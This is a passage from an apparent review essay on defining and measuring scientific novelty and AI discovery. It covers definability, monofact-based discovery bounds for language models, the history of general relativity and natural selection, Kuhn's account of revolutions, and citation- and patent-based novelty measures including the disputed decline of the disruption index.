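Their most useful observation is that learning counts as transformation only if it happens during exploration, not beforehand as preparation. They concede that where preparation ends is subjective in real cases, so we can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point. With a language model, people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it transforms anything, because they choose different starting points. If preparation ends when the developer finishes training, everything the released model does is exploration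 of a space that its training fixed. If preparation ends before reinforcement learning, whatever changes during reinforcement learning is a transformation. And if the notes a model writes during a long project count as part of its hypothesis, it can transform its space after release as well.

Anyone who builds a system on Boden's categories faces a similar choice. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turns her three kinds of creativity into three procedures for prompting a language model. The combinational procedure borrows a mechanism from a distant field, the exploratory one varies existing solutions under fixed rules, and the transformational one rewrites some of the rules. To run the transformational procedure, someone has to decide which of a task's requirements may change, and that decision determines what can count as a transformation.

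The procedures do behave differently. With GPT-4o, the transformational procedure did best at designing a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge, though each method had only ten tries at each task. On 100 tasks in which Qwen3-14B had to propose a scientific hypothesis, the exploratory procedure won 32.7% of its pairwise comparisons, against 25.5% for the next-best method. So Boden's categories can be useful for describing how to search, even if they don't provide a way to classify results.

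### New terms and old vocabulary

Logicians have a sharper test for whether a concept is new. Suppose a theory uses a new term alongside a vocabulary of accepted ones. The new term is definable if the theory implies a statement of the form "something is an X if and only if...", where everything after "if and only if" is in the accepted vocabulary. The definition can then replace the term wherever it appears. By this test, a concept is a recombination of old ones if its term is definable, and new otherwise.

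In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to prove that a new term in a theory cannot be defined from the old ones. It is enough to find two situations that both fit the theory and agree about all the old terms but disagree about the new one. If the old terms settled what the new one applied to, no such pair could exist. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse for standard (first-order) logic, that if no such pair exists, the old terms can define the new one.

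Whether velocity is a new concept or a recombination depends on what the old vocabulary can describe. If it can only describe where a ball is at a single instant, then a ball at rest and a ball passing through the same point at 10 metres a second have the same description but different velocities. By Padoa's method, velocity is therefore not definable, and counts as new. If the vocabulary can describe where the ball is at every instant, two balls with the same description must have the same velocity, so there is no such pair for Padoa's method to use. Velocity is then a recombination, definable as the limit of distance travelled divided by time taken, as the time shrinks to zero.

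Mass cannot be defined from position and time alone, even given a complete record of an object's positions over time. A single ball drifting in a straight line through empty space obeys Newton's laws whether its mass is one kilogram or two, and its positions over time are the same in both cases.

Definability is less sensitive to changes of description than the other definitions are. If two vocabularies can each define all of the other's terms, any further term definable in one is also definable in the other, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Judges would still have to agree on a starting vocabulary and a theory, which is realistic for geometry and mechanics but hard for a field like immunology.

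In mathematics, though, almost nothing counts as new under this test. Mathematicians can define practically all their concepts in set theory, where the only basic term beyond those of logic is "is a member of". This includes the whole numbers and the function that the Riemann hypothesis is about, and it will include most concepts that mathematicians or AI systems introduce in future. The test also ignores how hard it was to find a definition. People could measure positions and times in antiquity, but mathematicians made limits rigorous only in the nineteenth century. The test also applies only to terms, whereas many discoveries are claims in familiar terms, such as Hume's example that water can suffocate people.

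### True statements missing from the training data

The novelty of a claim can be defined relative to what a model has already seen. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a language model innovates if it gives any probability to outcomes that are not in its training data. They prove that a model that innovates must, with high probability, also hallucinate, meaning that it produces false statements. But their definition is very weak, because any model that can write a new sentence meets it.

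Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add truth to the definition, counting a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data. This alone would admit endless trivia, such as the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, so they also sort unseen statements by how likely each is to be true, given the data. Statements that are almost certain are obvious and count as already known. Statements with almost no chance of being true are arbitrary. Discoveries come from the frontier between these groups, where the probability of truth lies between two values, α and β.

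A model that makes claims on the frontier will get some of them wrong. Let γ be the average probability that its claims are true, weighted by how often the model makes each claim. The ratio of expected discoveries to expected false claims is then γ/(1 − γ). This is one discovery for every four false claims when γ is 0.2, one for one at 0.5, and nine for one at 0.9. However, claims that are nearly certain to be true are incremental science.

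The result follows almost directly from the definition of probability, but it implies that developers who train a model to avoid every uncertain claim will also train away its discoveries. However, the rate applies to the claims a model proposes, not to those a larger system finally reports. If a proof checker or a laboratory can reject the false claims, γ determines only how much testing is needed. The system must test 1/γ claims per discovery on average, which is five when γ is 0.2.

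The theory also sets a limit on the expected number of discoveries, using facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which Uzunoglu and colleagues call monofacts. The idea goes back to the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If ten of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 10/100, or 10%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear only once indicates how much of the world is missing from the training data.

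Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to show that a well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements really occur, must hallucinate at roughly the monofact rate or more. They assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, this left practically no room for discovery. Uzunoglu's team replaced the assumption with the frontier and derived two bounds. The chance that a model's output is a discovery is at most

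β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

and at least

α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − calibration error − smaller error terms),

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary. For example, suppose that the monofact rate is 20%, that α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, and that half of the unseen statements are arbitrary. If we ignore the error terms, between 1% and 10% of the output will be discoveries. In practice it is hard to estimate α and β, as the team acknowledges.

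Calibration error is added to the upper bound, so the bound is tight only for a model whose output closely matches the mix of statements in its training data. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct proofs shifts a model's output away from that mix by design. The bound may then be too high to exclude anything, so it is not a limit on what AI can discover.

### Experiments on materials and DNA

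The team tested whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries. In the materials experiment, a model had to give a material's exact formula. Its prompt listed the elements, some target properties and the positions of the atoms in the crystal, but not which element occupied each position. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a database of materials. The test materials first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot, after the knowledge cutoffs of both models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. The team varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%.

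Both models made steadily more discoveries as this share rose. With 16 attempts at each material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas at a share of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Without the atom positions, it found fewer, but the gain was about the same, from 13.9% to 20.6%.

In the genomics experiment, the models received a 200-base stretch of DNA and a desired change in its regulatory activity in three types of human cell. They had to propose the single edit that would produce the change. A monofact in this experiment was a sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. Discoveries again rose with the monofact rate.

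The researchers also ruled out the simpler explanation that discoveries increased because sets with more monofacts are more varied. They built sets of 10,000 examples that all drew on 5,000 combinations of elements, and discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. When they trained the model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration got worse and that relationship disappeared, as the theory predicts. Training on DNA data alone did little to help with materials, but training on a mixture of DNA and materials data helped.

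These results show that rare examples help a model guess correctly beyond its training data, but they test the theory only loosely. In the theory, a monofact is a single statement, whereas in the materials experiment it is a combination of elements. With no monofacts, the model still found 21.3% of the new formulas, presumably because it had learned a good deal of chemistry before the experiment.

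Discoveries also increased in a different way from what the theory describes. On materials held back from the 2024 snapshot, a higher monofact rate led to more unseen formulas, both correct and incorrect. On the later materials, 98% to 99% of the model's output was unseen at every monofact rate, but more of it was correct as the rate rose, so the model made fewer errors per discovery.

The discoveries were also modest, since each model was reconstructing something people had already recorded, and in the materials task it had the crystal's layout. But the scoring was strict, because a different formula that met every requirement still counted as wrong.

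### Novelty as search cost

Any definition of novelty based on what follows from existing knowledge has a problem in mathematics, where theorems are derived from axioms by accepted rules. If every result derivable from what is known were a recombination, every theorem would be one, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and only new axioms would count as discoveries. Defining the frontier of knowledge by how probable results are has the same problem, because a perfect reasoner who knew the axioms would give every theorem a probability of 1, making every theorem obvious.

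With unlimited time, a very simple program could prove every theorem by going through every string of symbols in order of length, checking whether each one is a valid proof, and recording what it proves. Nobody has unlimited time, so how hard a theorem is depends on how long a real searcher would take to reach it.

Wiggins counted an idea as reachable if a search gets to it after any number of steps, and Ritchie added a definition of reachable in *m* steps. We can then measure an idea's degree of novelty as the smallest *m* for which a given searcher can reach it.

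Suppose that a theorem has just one proof, with 100 steps and 20 possible moves at each step, and that a searcher learns only at the end whether an attempt has worked. Choosing at random would take about 10^130 attempts on average. A searcher who picks the right move half the time would need about 10^30. One who is right 90% of the time would need about 38,000, which a computer could manage, and one who is right 99% of the time would need about three. How hard it is to find the same proof therefore depends heavily on how well the searcher chooses moves.

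*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) takes the view that exploration and transformation differ in degree rather than in kind. Its program designs spaceships for arcade games. The program searches for ships that are as different from one another as possible, then trains a neural network to compress them, which brings out the patterns they share. It uses these patterns as a new measure of difference and searches again. The rules for a valid ship never change, so the first search could in principle have found any of the later ships, but it was very unlikely to. Liapis and colleagues compare this to a painter who takes up a new technique.

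They accept that some limits are absolute, and their own program has one. It builds ships from columns that each have at most one black bar, so it could never draw a ship with a porthole, however long it ran. Language models have no comparable limit, because they can in principle write any text of reasonable length. If a model can't find an idea by thinking, the most likely reason is that the model gives the idea too low a probability.

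The amount of search needed also depends on what the searcher knows at the start. Uzunoglu and colleagues show this by varying the prompt for a gpt-oss-20b model that they had trained entirely on monofacts. In 16 attempts, the model found 13.9% of the new materials when given only the elements and 27.8% when given the full prompt. They then added some or all of an explanation that Claude Opus 5 had written after being given the answer. Half of the explanation raised the figure to 56.4%, and all of it to 97.3%. We should therefore ask what hints a mathematician gave before we credit a model with a proof.

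Search effort gives a scale with no natural cut-off. To draw a line, we would have to choose a reference class, meaning the people, with their tools, time and money, whose ability sets the standard. We would also have to estimate the effort needed before the discovery, since afterwards anyone can look up the answer. We can do this for a model by running it many times without the answer, but we can't repeat history to see how often someone would discover Kepler's elliptical orbits.

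A result can take a lot of effort to find without being important. Finding the prime factors of a random 300-digit number could take a huge amount of computing, and nobody would care what they were. Röntgen's search took little effort because he used familiar equipment, yet X-rays were among the most surprising discoveries of the century.

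## Relativity and natural selection as historical test cases

Skeptics usually cite Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity as a discovery that recombination could not have produced. Hassabis built his proposed test of AI around it, and Wolf named his ideal model after Einstein. The theory replaced Newton's gravity, a force that acts instantly across empty space, with the curvature of space and time. Einstein worked on it for eight years and left notebooks and letters, so historians can follow much of the discovery step by step.

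### From 1907 to November 1915

Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) ruled out influences that travel faster than light, so Newton's theory of gravity, in which gravity acts instantly, needed replacing. In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein tried to understand why two kinds of mass are equal in Newton's physics. One determines how hard a body is to accelerate, and the other determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Their equality explains why all bodies fall at the same rate, but nothing in Newton's theory requires it.

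*Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011) traces the principle of equivalence to the puzzle of why all objects fall at the same rate. According to the principle, nobody inside a small closed lift can tell whether it is resting on the earth or accelerating through empty space. In an accelerating lift, the floor rises to meet every dropped object at the same rate, whatever its weight, so equal rates of fall are no longer a coincidence. The principle also implies that gravity bends light, because a beam crossing an accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to the walls.

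By August 1912 Einstein had concluded that the metric should replace Newton's gravitational potential. The metric is a set of ten numbers at each point that fixes the distances and times between neighbouring events. He needed equations for how matter shapes the metric but didn't know the mathematics. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, found that Bernhard Riemann, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had already developed it for curved spaces in general.

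The simplest candidate was Rᵢₖ = κTᵢₖ, where Rᵢₖ describes curvature, Tᵢₖ describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant. Combined with the conservation of energy, it implies that matter like dust has the same density everywhere, which rules out stars. Einstein fixed the weak-gravity version by subtracting a term, which gave him the weak-gravity form of the final theory three years early. But he gave up this equation because it made space around the sun slightly curved, and he was sure that weak, unchanging gravity leaves space flat and affects only time.

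Einstein was wrong to think that curved space conflicted with Newton's theory, because the curvature changes a planet's acceleration only in proportion to the square of its speed relative to light, about one part in a hundred million for the earth. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, think the main trouble was that Einstein imposed extra conditions on his coordinates, to recover Newton's law and conserve energy, and treated them as permanent parts of the theory. This left the theory too rigid to cover accelerated motion, which it was meant to cover. Either way, the rejection rested more on Einstein's own physical assumptions than on a slip by Grossmann.

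In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a draft theory with equations modelled on James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested it on Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. The draft gave 5/12 of the right answer, or about 18 arcseconds. Einstein defended it for two years anyway, until he found that it could not treat the effects of rotation as gravity and that his proof of its uniqueness was worthless. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on 25 November, had the final equations:

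Rᵢₖ − ½Rgᵢₖ = κTᵢₖ

Here gᵢₖ is the metric and R is the overall curvature at a point.

Einstein later said that he had found the field equations of general relativity by choosing the most natural mathematics. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, found that his writings from the time contradict this. They think he changed one definition in the framework he had built around the 1913 equations, and that this led him back to the equations he had rejected. He presented the mathematical argument because it was simpler, and soon forgot the other argument.

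### Zahavy's argument for a leap

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history to argue that today's language models could not have invented the theory. Zahavy takes three kinds of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies known rules, induction finds patterns in many cases, and abduction proposes a new rule or cause to explain something surprising.

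Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's laws already fitted the data extremely well, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, Mercury's orbit, on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. An AI system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it only draws consequences from premises, and the principle of equivalence was a new premise. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have leapt to this premise, and thinks he did so by imagining the physical sensation of falling. A system trained on text has never had that sensation, so Zahavy proposes simulated worlds in which an AI could act and experiment.

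Zahavy concedes that an AI system might notice the conflict between Maxwell's theory and Newton's, that proposing a field theory of gravity by copying Maxwell is deduction, and that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations. He does not make the same concession about choosing those assumptions.

He is right that very few observations contradicted Newton, but errors aren't the only reason to look for a new theory. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also data, and experimenters had confirmed it to about one part in a billion by the time Einstein finished. A learner that looks for short descriptions benefits from explaining why two quantities always agree. Zahavy replies that general relativity's simplicity was visible only at the end, and that such a learner would have added Vulcan first. This is a good objection to a system that accepts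 only immediate improvements, but not to one that can pursue a promising idea for years. Special relativity also gave every theorist a reason to replace Newton's gravity, and the physicists Gunnar Nordström and Gustav Mie were trying to do so at the same time as Einstein.

Zahavy's claim about bodily sensation is weaker. It relies heavily on Einstein's recollections, and Einstein misremembered how he found the equations in 1915. Some leaps also involved no bodily sensation. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) give the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of size E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h a constant. They are right that no physical sensation suggested this, but they also say that Planck was trying to escape classical physics' absurd prediction that a hot body radiates infinite energy.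 Most historians think this prediction played little part. Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements, then looked for a derivation.

In *Abduction Without a Body*, Farmer (2026) describes a kind of abduction that consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. Farmer reports that a model, given a diagram from research on gravitational waves, proposed and then verified that the diagram's central mathematical structure matched one that astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies. Farmer accepts that one case can refute the claim that this never happens but can't show how often it does.

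Balani and Panda suggest that the principle of equivalence may be an identification of this sort. If so, Zahavy's leap and the recombination thesis are compatible, because the principle combines acceleration and gravity even though Einstein did not reach it by logic.

Whether a discovery requires a leap also depends on what is already known. *Critical Comments* records that at a 1957 conference the physicist Richard Feynman approached gravity "forgetting about Einstein". He asked what sort of field could carry a force like the one between masses. He imagined physicists trying the simplest kinds first, and expected them sooner or later to reach a more complicated one, called spin 2, and develop it by analogy with electromagnetism. This route leads to Einstein's equations largely by deduction. But Feynman already knew the theory he was trying to reach, and he could draw on decades of quantum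 field theory that nobody had in 1907. With the knowledge available in 1957, deriving general relativity was much closer to a calculation than to the leap it required in 1907.

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) try to measure one part of the leap, giving up the natural answer when it cannot be right. In their simplest puzzle, a hidden set sits between two known sets of one element each, so the natural guess is that it has one element too. But the constraints require an operation that changes something in the hidden set, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves alone the element linked to the known data. The hidden set can have at most three elements, so it must have exactly three, one that stays put and two that swap. On longer chains of such sets, three leading models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the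 correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them.

Shi and colleagues point out that the models received the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to find his own. He also had to discover that one of his constraints, flat space, was false.

### What recombination leaves out

The case for recombination is strong if we look at the parts of general relativity. Einstein took the idea of a field from Maxwell, the geometry from Riemann and his successors, and the equality of the two masses from Newton's physics. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Einstein was no lone genius*, describe how the insights of lesser-known friends and colleagues also found their way into the final version.

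Listing the ideas that went into general relativity does not explain why Einstein was the one who combined them. Physicists had known for more than two centuries that all bodies fall alike, and Riemann's geometry was half a century old. Most physicists saw the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a fact to measure rather than a clue. The list also does not explain why Einstein worked for eight years on a problem that hardly troubled astronomers. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, suggests that convictions about how the world ought to be, such as Einstein's belief in its unity, guide a scientist's search where data cannot. If so, these convictions are part of the search method, and the recombination thesis leaves that method out.

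Zahavy's leap, however, accounts for very little of the work after 1907. The principle of equivalence did not determine the theory, because Nordström's rival theory, which Einstein and Adriaan Fokker reformulated in 1914, also satisfies the principle and is mathematically consistent. Nordström's theory predicts that Mercury's orbit turns the wrong way and that the sun does not bend starlight. Observations were therefore needed to choose between two theories that both fit the leap. One of Einstein's guiding ideas was also partly mistaken. He believed that equations valid in all coordinate systems would automatically make all motion relative, but according to Janssen and Renn they do not. A model given all of Einstein's assumptions would have had to work out which ones to drop.

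The mathematician David Hilbert submitted his own paper on the field equations five days before Einstein submitted his last one. Historians still argue about what Hilbert's paper originally contained, although Straumann sees no reason to think that Einstein borrowed from it. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the theory that summer and was working from Einstein's premises, so his paper is weaker evidence for recombination than its timing suggests. How close he came fits Zahavy's view that the equations were within reach once someone had supplied the assumptions.

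### Darwin and Wallace

Natural selection is a better example of recombination. Charles Darwin read Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1838. Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles at regular intervals while food supply grows only by a fixed amount in each interval, so many people must die early. Darwin applied this to all living things. If offspring vary, inherit their parents' differences, and mostly die before breeding, then traits that help survival will spread. In 1858 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace remembered reading Malthus and came to the same conclusion. He sent his account to Darwin, and that July Darwin's friends presented both men's work at the Linnean Society in London.

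Each premise of natural selection was familiar, and the conclusion follows from them almost by deduction. When Thomas Huxley, the biologist who became Darwin's great defender, first understood the idea, he thought, "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" The idea allowed biologists to explain without a designer why organisms suit their surroundings, which is a deep change of rules in Boden's sense. An obvious recombination of known ideas can therefore transform a field.

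Reading Malthus was not enough to produce the theory of natural selection, since economists and politicians had been reading the *Essay* for forty years before Darwin did. Besides having read Malthus, Darwin and Wallace had both collected specimens across groups of islands, already believed that species change, and wanted to know how.

Darwin and Wallace combined partly different ideas to reach what we call the same discovery, natural selection. Darwin reasoned from how farmers and pigeon breeders change animals by choosing which ones to breed. Wallace argued in his essay that domestic animals tell us little about wild ones.

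### Whether a discovery made twice must be a recombination

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, by Newton and Gottfried Leibniz. They concluded that once a culture has the necessary elements, an invention becomes more or less inevitable. Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that others would have made many of the discoveries now credited to one person if publication had not stopped the competition.

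Even if Merton is right and genius matters less than it seems, a discovery made by several people independently isn't necessarily a recombination of known ideas. Between 1610 and 1612 at least four people independently observed sunspots with the telescope, then a new instrument. They found a new phenomenon, which is the clearest exception to the recombination thesis. Discoveries that change a field's rules can also have several discoverers. Franceschelli and Musolesi chose the derivation of a new non-Euclidean geometry as an example of the purest transformational creativity. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each published a non-Euclidean geometry around 1830, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had privately reached similar results.

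Chance can also produce multiple discoveries, even if none is inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 with blindfolded men picking apples. If 1,000 scientists each made one of 1,000 possible discoveries at random, then on average 368 discoveries would have no discoverer, 368 would have one, 184 two, 61 three and 15 four. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 three and 17 four. These counts are close to the model's, although it predicts too few cases with six or more discoverers.

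In this model, more discoveries have one author than have several, even though every discovery is equally easy. So the fact that only Einstein reached general relativity is little evidence of how hard it was to discover. He could have been the only discoverer by luck, and once he published, others could no longer discover it independently.

Multiple discoveries are useful evidence of how reachable an idea was. We can't rerun history to measure this, but when two people find an idea separately, we have something like two runs. Wallace's independent discovery of natural selection shows that by 1858 it was within reach of a well-travelled naturalist with no university education.

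To count runs in this way, we have to decide when two people have found the same thing. In a 1959 essay, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn examined the conservation of energy, a favourite example of simultaneous discovery. He counted twelve scientists who grasped essential parts of the idea between about 1830 and 1850, and found that no two of them had said quite the same thing. Their ideas seemed to agree only because later physicists knew what the ideas had in common.

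### Kuhn's normal and revolutionary science

The idea that science advances in two different ways comes mainly from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, an accepted achievement from which they learn which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. They solve puzzles within it and blame failures on the scientist rather than the paradigm. When serious failures accumulate, the field enters a crisis, and a revolution may follow that replaces the old paradigm with a new one. In Kuhn's terms, Wolf's straight-A student is doing normal science, and his Copernicus is a revolutionary.

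General relativity fits Kuhn's pattern of crisis followed by revolution poorly, because the theory of gravity was not in crisis. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn conceded that crises usually, but not always, precede revolutions. He also stopped relying on one broad sense of "paradigm" after the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 different uses of the word in his book.

Kuhn's account of who experiences a revolution is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a test. He wrote that a revolution need not be large, and may involve a community of fewer than twenty-five people and look like ordinary progress to everyone else. He thought Röntgen's X-rays overturned the expectations of physicists who worked with the same equipment, while astronomers could simply add them to what they knew. So calling a discovery "revolutionary" requires naming the community, just as calling it a "recombination" requires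 naming the building blocks. If communities can be this small, revolutions are common, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected that the sharp contrast with normal science then becomes a difference of degree.

Historians who agree on which community's judgment counts can still date a discovery differently. Most biologists accepted evolution within a couple of decades of Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859), but many doubted natural selection until the 1930s. The historian Peter Bowler has therefore argued that the nineteenth-century revolution was largely non-Darwinian. In 1880, a judge would have had good reason to classify natural selection as a disputed hypothesis.

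Kuhn ran into the same difficulty. Textbooks date the quantum revolution to Planck's work of 1900. In a 1978 book, Kuhn argued that Planck had used the energy units only as a counting device, without believing that a body's energy really comes in steps. He dated the break with classical physics to the work of Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest about five years later. Many historians rejected this, although both sides were working from the same papers by Planck.

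## Measuring novelty in papers, patents and research proposals

Historians judge discoveries one at a time, but other researchers have tried to measure novelty by counting. Scientific papers cite earlier work and patent offices sort inventions into technical categories, so a computer can search millions of documents for unusual combinations of citations or categories without understanding the documents. In another approach, experts rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

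### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, treated a paper's reference list as a record of what the paper combines. They took every pair of works that a paper cited, noted which two journals the works came from, and counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all papers that year. Then they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received, to see how often the pair would occur by chance. The score of a pair is

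z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

Suppose two journals occur together 100 times on average after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 10. A real count of 300 gives a z of 20, so the pair is conventional, while a real count of 60 gives a z of −4, so the pair is rarer than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored about 22 with *Experientia* and about −18 with *Life Sciences*.

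A paper that cites seven works from seven journals has 21 journal pairs, each with a score. The median score shows how conventional most of the paper's combinations are. The tenth percentile, the third-lowest of the 21, shows how unusual its oddest ones are. Uzzi's team called a paper conventional if its median was in the upper half of all papers' medians, and novel if its tenth percentile was below zero.

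They then looked at "hits", the 5% of papers with the most citations after eight years. Among papers from the 1990s, 9.11% of those that were both conventional and novel became hits, compared with 5.82% of those that were only conventional, 5.33% of those that were only novel, and 2.05% of those that were neither. The pattern held across most of a sample of 17.9 million papers. Uzzi's team points out that Darwin's *Origin* fits the pattern because it opens with the familiar subject of breeding dogs, cattle and birds.

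The result is about popularity, though. Because the score is based on journals, a paper that joins two ideas nobody had connected will look ordinary if both came from journals that people often cite together. The standard is also lax, since about 41% of papers had a tenth percentile below zero.

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) measures novelty in content as well as in the journals cited. It models research as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items. The model predicts which sets of keywords and cited journals will appear together, and a paper counts as surprising if the model gave its set a low probability. Across tens of millions of papers and patents, surprise predicted a place in the top 10% by citations, and the surprising work tended to come from researchers who had crossed into a distant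 discipline. This measure is close to defining novelty as how improbable a result is given existing knowledge in the field, but the model represents that knowledge only through keywords and journal names.

### New codes and new combinations in patents

The US patent office gives each invention one or more codes for the technologies responsible for its novelty. For example, one code covers measuring and testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. An invention can therefore introduce a new code, combine existing codes in a new way, or reuse an existing combination. Kim and colleagues (2016) also divide inventions this way.

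Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, counted patents, the technology codes assigned to them, and the combinations of those codes from 1790 to 2010. For example, five patents with the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E contain five codes but four combinations, because AB occurs twice. In the real data, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination, and this share barely changed in two centuries. New codes kept pace with patents until about 1870 and then became rare, although the patent office now has about 161,000 codes. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

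The coding system produces part of this pattern, which looks like the best statistical evidence for the recombination thesis. When the patent office creates a code, it also applies the code to every earlier patent that used the technology. A technology that examiners first recognised in 1990 may therefore enter the data in 1880, if a patent from that year contains it. The early burst of new codes is also partly an artefact, since inventors in the first decades were rushing to patent technologies that already existed.

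Whether an invention counts as a new building block also depends on how finely the patent office divides technology. The patent for recombinant DNA has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class. By this measure it is a fairly narrow combination, even though the technique founded genetic engineering. Youn and colleagues state that their method does not measure the quality of inventions.

The same data show that inventors choose their combinations. About 40% of patents reuse an existing combination, which would almost never happen if inventors drew codes at random from the huge number of possible sets. Most combinations that Weitzman's model allows never become patents.

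### The disruption index

Reference lists and patent codes describe what went into a work. The disruption index, or CD index, measures what later authors do with it. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

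Suppose that within five years six papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its sources, and two cite only the sources. The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If instead two papers cited only the new paper and six cited it along with its sources, the score would be −0.4. The idea is that readers of a disruptive paper no longer need its sources, while a consolidating paper, which scores below zero, leads readers back to them.

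*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons, which also led to a Nobel prize, scored −0.22 because later papers that cited it also cited the theorems it built on.

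Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Patent scores fell similarly from 1980. The number of highly disruptive works hardly changed, so they became a smaller share of a much larger literature. Park's team saw a related change in titles, where words such as "produce" and "measure" gave way to words such as "improve" and "use".

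### The dispute over the decline

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a flaw in how the index treats missing data. If a database records no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, so once anyone cites the paper its score is *F*/*F*, or 1, the maximum. The main database held 972,161 papers with a score of 1. A bug in plotting software had dropped them from the published charts, but they still counted towards the averages.

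The critics checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found references in 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents. The share of records missing their references shrank as the databases improved. When the critics removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents.

*Nature* published the criticism in August 2026, together with a reply. In an earlier version of that reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) objected that the critics had sampled papers from a different database, in which a fifth of the entries were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Curious George children's books. Of the 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in the original database, which had proper references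 for 45 of them. When Park, Leahey and Funk applied the critics' statistical correction to the original data, the average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's.

VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, said almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, Park's business school, said the decline remains and is large. Both claims are consistent with the numbers. The corrected fall of 0.082 is statistically solid, but it is less than a quarter of the 0.36 first reported for the physical sciences. The comparison is rough because the corrected figure covers all fields and also adjusts for other changes in citation habits. Still, most of the original drop seems to have come from something other than scientists breaking less with the past.

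Reference lists have also grown longer. A paper with 50 references is more likely than one with ten to share a reference with some later paper, which increases *B* and *R* and lowers its score even if it is equally original. This is one reason Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, reject the reported decline in disruptiveness. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that in their reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. For patents, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive ones has risen since 1980. In contrast, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the original authors, list 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies share the weaknesses of citation data, so those that use text,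 or the rate at which new firms displace old ones, are stronger evidence.

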